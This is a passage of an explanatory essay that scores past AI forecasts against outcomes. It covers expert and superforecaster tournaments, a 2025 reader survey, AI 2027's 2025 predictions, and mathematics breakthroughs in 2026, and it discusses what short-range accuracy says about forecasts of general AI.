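The forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

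Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

This result supports extrapolation in AI less than it seems to. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores change quickly, and someone who assumed AI would stay at its 2022 level would have been wrong about all four outcomes in the table.

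The tournament's organisers had also hoped that argument would bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months, although participants were paid to share their best arguments.

### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast the following year. The 421 people who answered were not typical, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

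Epoch AI analysed the answers. The last column of the table, calculated from its figures, compares how far each score rose with how far the median forecaster expected it to rise:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of the forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
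| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

(About a third of the forecasters answered before the results of OpenAI's o3 raised some of the starting scores.)

These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's for 2022. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Some of the accuracy is luck. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. The OSWorld forecast looked more accurate when Epoch AI first wrote about it, because Epoch AI then knew only of a score of 66.3%.

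Forecasters' stated reasons help explain the two largest misses. On Cybench, many did not extend the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected the score to keep climbing until the benchmark saturated at around 90%. But all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a model scoring 88% would have had to solve more than all of them combined.

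The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew 4.8-fold.

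They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to only 0.6%.

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's decisions are too few to conclude much from. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the forecast for it could be scored.

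### The predictions in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, contained dozens of checkable predictions about the rest of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the measurable ones with what happened and estimated, for each, how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

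The scenario was furthest off on software benchmarks. In it, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. But the company's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

Estimates of how far reality lagged behind the scenario depend on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories and then across them, which put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. A simple average of all the predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They gave the time horizon two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress on this measure was 4% faster than in a typical run of the team's model at the scenario's speed, but 66% as fast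 as the curve on the graph.

These choices affect the dates. In AI 2027, AI takes over all of a company's coding early in 2027, about 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 32 and 51 months, until late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen in August 2027 and December 2028. This arithmetic assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

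The forecasters graded their own predictions and had to estimate some of the outcomes. They scored AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of it for early 2025. But they published specific predictions and a spreadsheet of the results, so readers could check the other grades.

### The expert panel and the mathematics of 2026

Only a few of the LEAP expert panel's forecasts have come due. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models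 had already solved three between them.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the six remaining problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

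On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had proposed the initial strategy, and the proof was found with Claude in about six weeks. It is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

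By the Brier score, 60% was a reasonable answer. It scores 0.16, while the quarter of the experts who said 30% or less score at least 0.49. But the question allowed 15 years, and AI needed about one. If an expert thinks the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years means a yearly chance of

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

The panel did not say how it would spread the probability over the years, but most experts probably expected AI to improve, which would put even less of it in the early years. Later forecasts support this reading, including one from as late as summer 2026 that gave a 5% chance for that year. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

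A question about the prize itself would still be open. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem but requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait, so the earliest possible award is late 2028. The institute also says a computer check is not enough because mathematicians have to understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

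The two proofs were part of a much larger change. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. Someone who had extended the average rate for those years into 2026 would have expected about one solution.

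The size of the jump depends on which problems one counts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released in October, from about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. OpenAI said 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. The results address 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list that AI models had ranked by importance. Neither list existed when the panel made its forecast, so nobody had a long series of past counts to extend.

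The Riemann proof also settles Hilbert's guess from the 1920s about the order in which three theorems would be proved. They were proved in exactly the reverse order.

### Which methods did best, and how far ahead

The table collects the main cases, with a few from earlier sections:

| Forecast | Made | Method | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats chess champion between 1998 and 2009 (median answer) | 1989 | Poll of specialists | 1997 | Too late |
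| Program beats chess champion, from the trend in playing strength | 1990 | Extrapolation | 1997 | Almost none |
| Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 2020 | Input to Cotra's model | 10.7-fold | Too slow |
| 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 2021 | Paid forecasters | 50.3% | Too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% and 8.6% chance | 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
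| 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | Reader survey | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | Reader survey | 80.9% | Too high |
| Three companies earn $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | Around end of 2024 | Reader survey | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI 2027's measures for 2025 | April 2025 | Scenario | About 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Too fast |
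| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040: 60% chance | 2025 | Expert panel | 2026 | Probably too late |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | Late 2025 | Expert panel | At least 33% | Too low |
| Longest time horizon is 24 hours at end of 2026 | January 2026 | Cotra's judgement | About 40 hours by November | Too low |

The errors do not grow steadily with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Hypermind's forecasters missed by 38 percentage points on MATH ten months ahead, while AI Digest's readers missed by less than one point on FrontierMath a year ahead. Kurzweil was nearly right seven years ahead. Short-range forecasts went badly wrong when a single advance, such as Minerva, arrived before the deadline.

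Extrapolation has the best record where researchers had measured steady progress for years. It did well on chess, and AI Digest's readers would have done better on Cybench if more of them had used it. It would have failed on MATH in 2022, when published scores existed for only a couple of models, and on open problems in 2026, when earlier progress had been almost flat. Forecasts of the loss from a fixed training recipe are even more accurate (Marin's came within 0.2%), but few people outside AI companies need to know that loss.

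The evidence on who forecasts AI best is less clear. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but both groups' forecasts were too low. The chess participants and the LEAP panel also underestimated progress, despite their expertise.

### How much a few related outcomes can show

Eight of the 12 forecasts in the table underestimated AI. We can't conclude that two thirds of all forecasts do, because some kinds of forecast resolve sooner than others. If AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, a question about whether it will do so by 2040 resolves immediately as a yes. If AI makes no progress on these problems, the question stays open for another 14 years. So the long-range questions that have already resolved are mostly ones where progress was fast.

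Forecasts of general AI have the opposite bias, because we already know that a prediction of arrival by 2000 was wrong but can't yet say that of a prediction of 2050. All the forecasts of human-level AI that we can already mark as wrong, including 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, were too early.

Questions with a fixed date, such as what the score on MATH would be in June 2022, avoid both problems, but their outcomes are closely related. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all test language models on questions with definite answers, so a general improvement in those models raises all four results.

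The tournament's probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose first that the four outcomes were independent. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives the chance that all four would happen:

- experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.2%
- superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts gave what happened about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who started with even odds on which group understood AI better would now be more than 98% sure it was the experts. But if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, the olympiad gold. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7, so the same person would be only 79% sure. The right answer is somewhere between these, and nobody has measured where.

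Several forecasters can also be wrong in the same way at once, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, because surveys, markets and models have all moved that way. But many of those forecasts come from people who read the same METR charts and one another's posts, so their agreement deserves less weight than the review gives it.

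Its low rating for specific dates is easier to defend. Sarma and colleagues stress that no forecaster has a record of predicting correctly when AGI will arrive, and that few independent teams have tried to reproduce the influential models. They also cite Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, although that comparison contains a spreadsheet error.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range forecasts

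If people who forecast next year's benchmarks well were also good at predicting when general AI will arrive, we could test them now and trust their longer-term predictions. The tournament's organisers looked for a connection by comparing participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with the risks they saw by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, with the most accurate forecasters about as worried as the least accurate.

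The forecasters who were accurate over the short run disagreed with one another about the long run, so identifying them doesn't tell us which long-run view to adopt. Their skill may still be useful over longer periods, but we can't yet check forecasts for 2100 against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues add that someone can be well calibrated on precise questions about the next year or two and poorly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future.

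AI Digest's survey produced a similar result. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, which would naively mean that AI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would also support the later dates, since the people who gave them were about as accurate.

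Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A correct forecast of next year's score supports a forecaster's estimate of the rate of progress, but not her estimate of the score at which AI could replace a worker.

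Very few long-range forecasts of general AI are old enough to judge. In a 1973 survey, AI researchers most commonly estimated that computers would take more than 50 years to match an adult human's intelligence. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that this estimate would prove right if computers had not done so by 2023, and they had not. But the estimate gave little information, because it would be right whether they did so in 2024 or in 4000.

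The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
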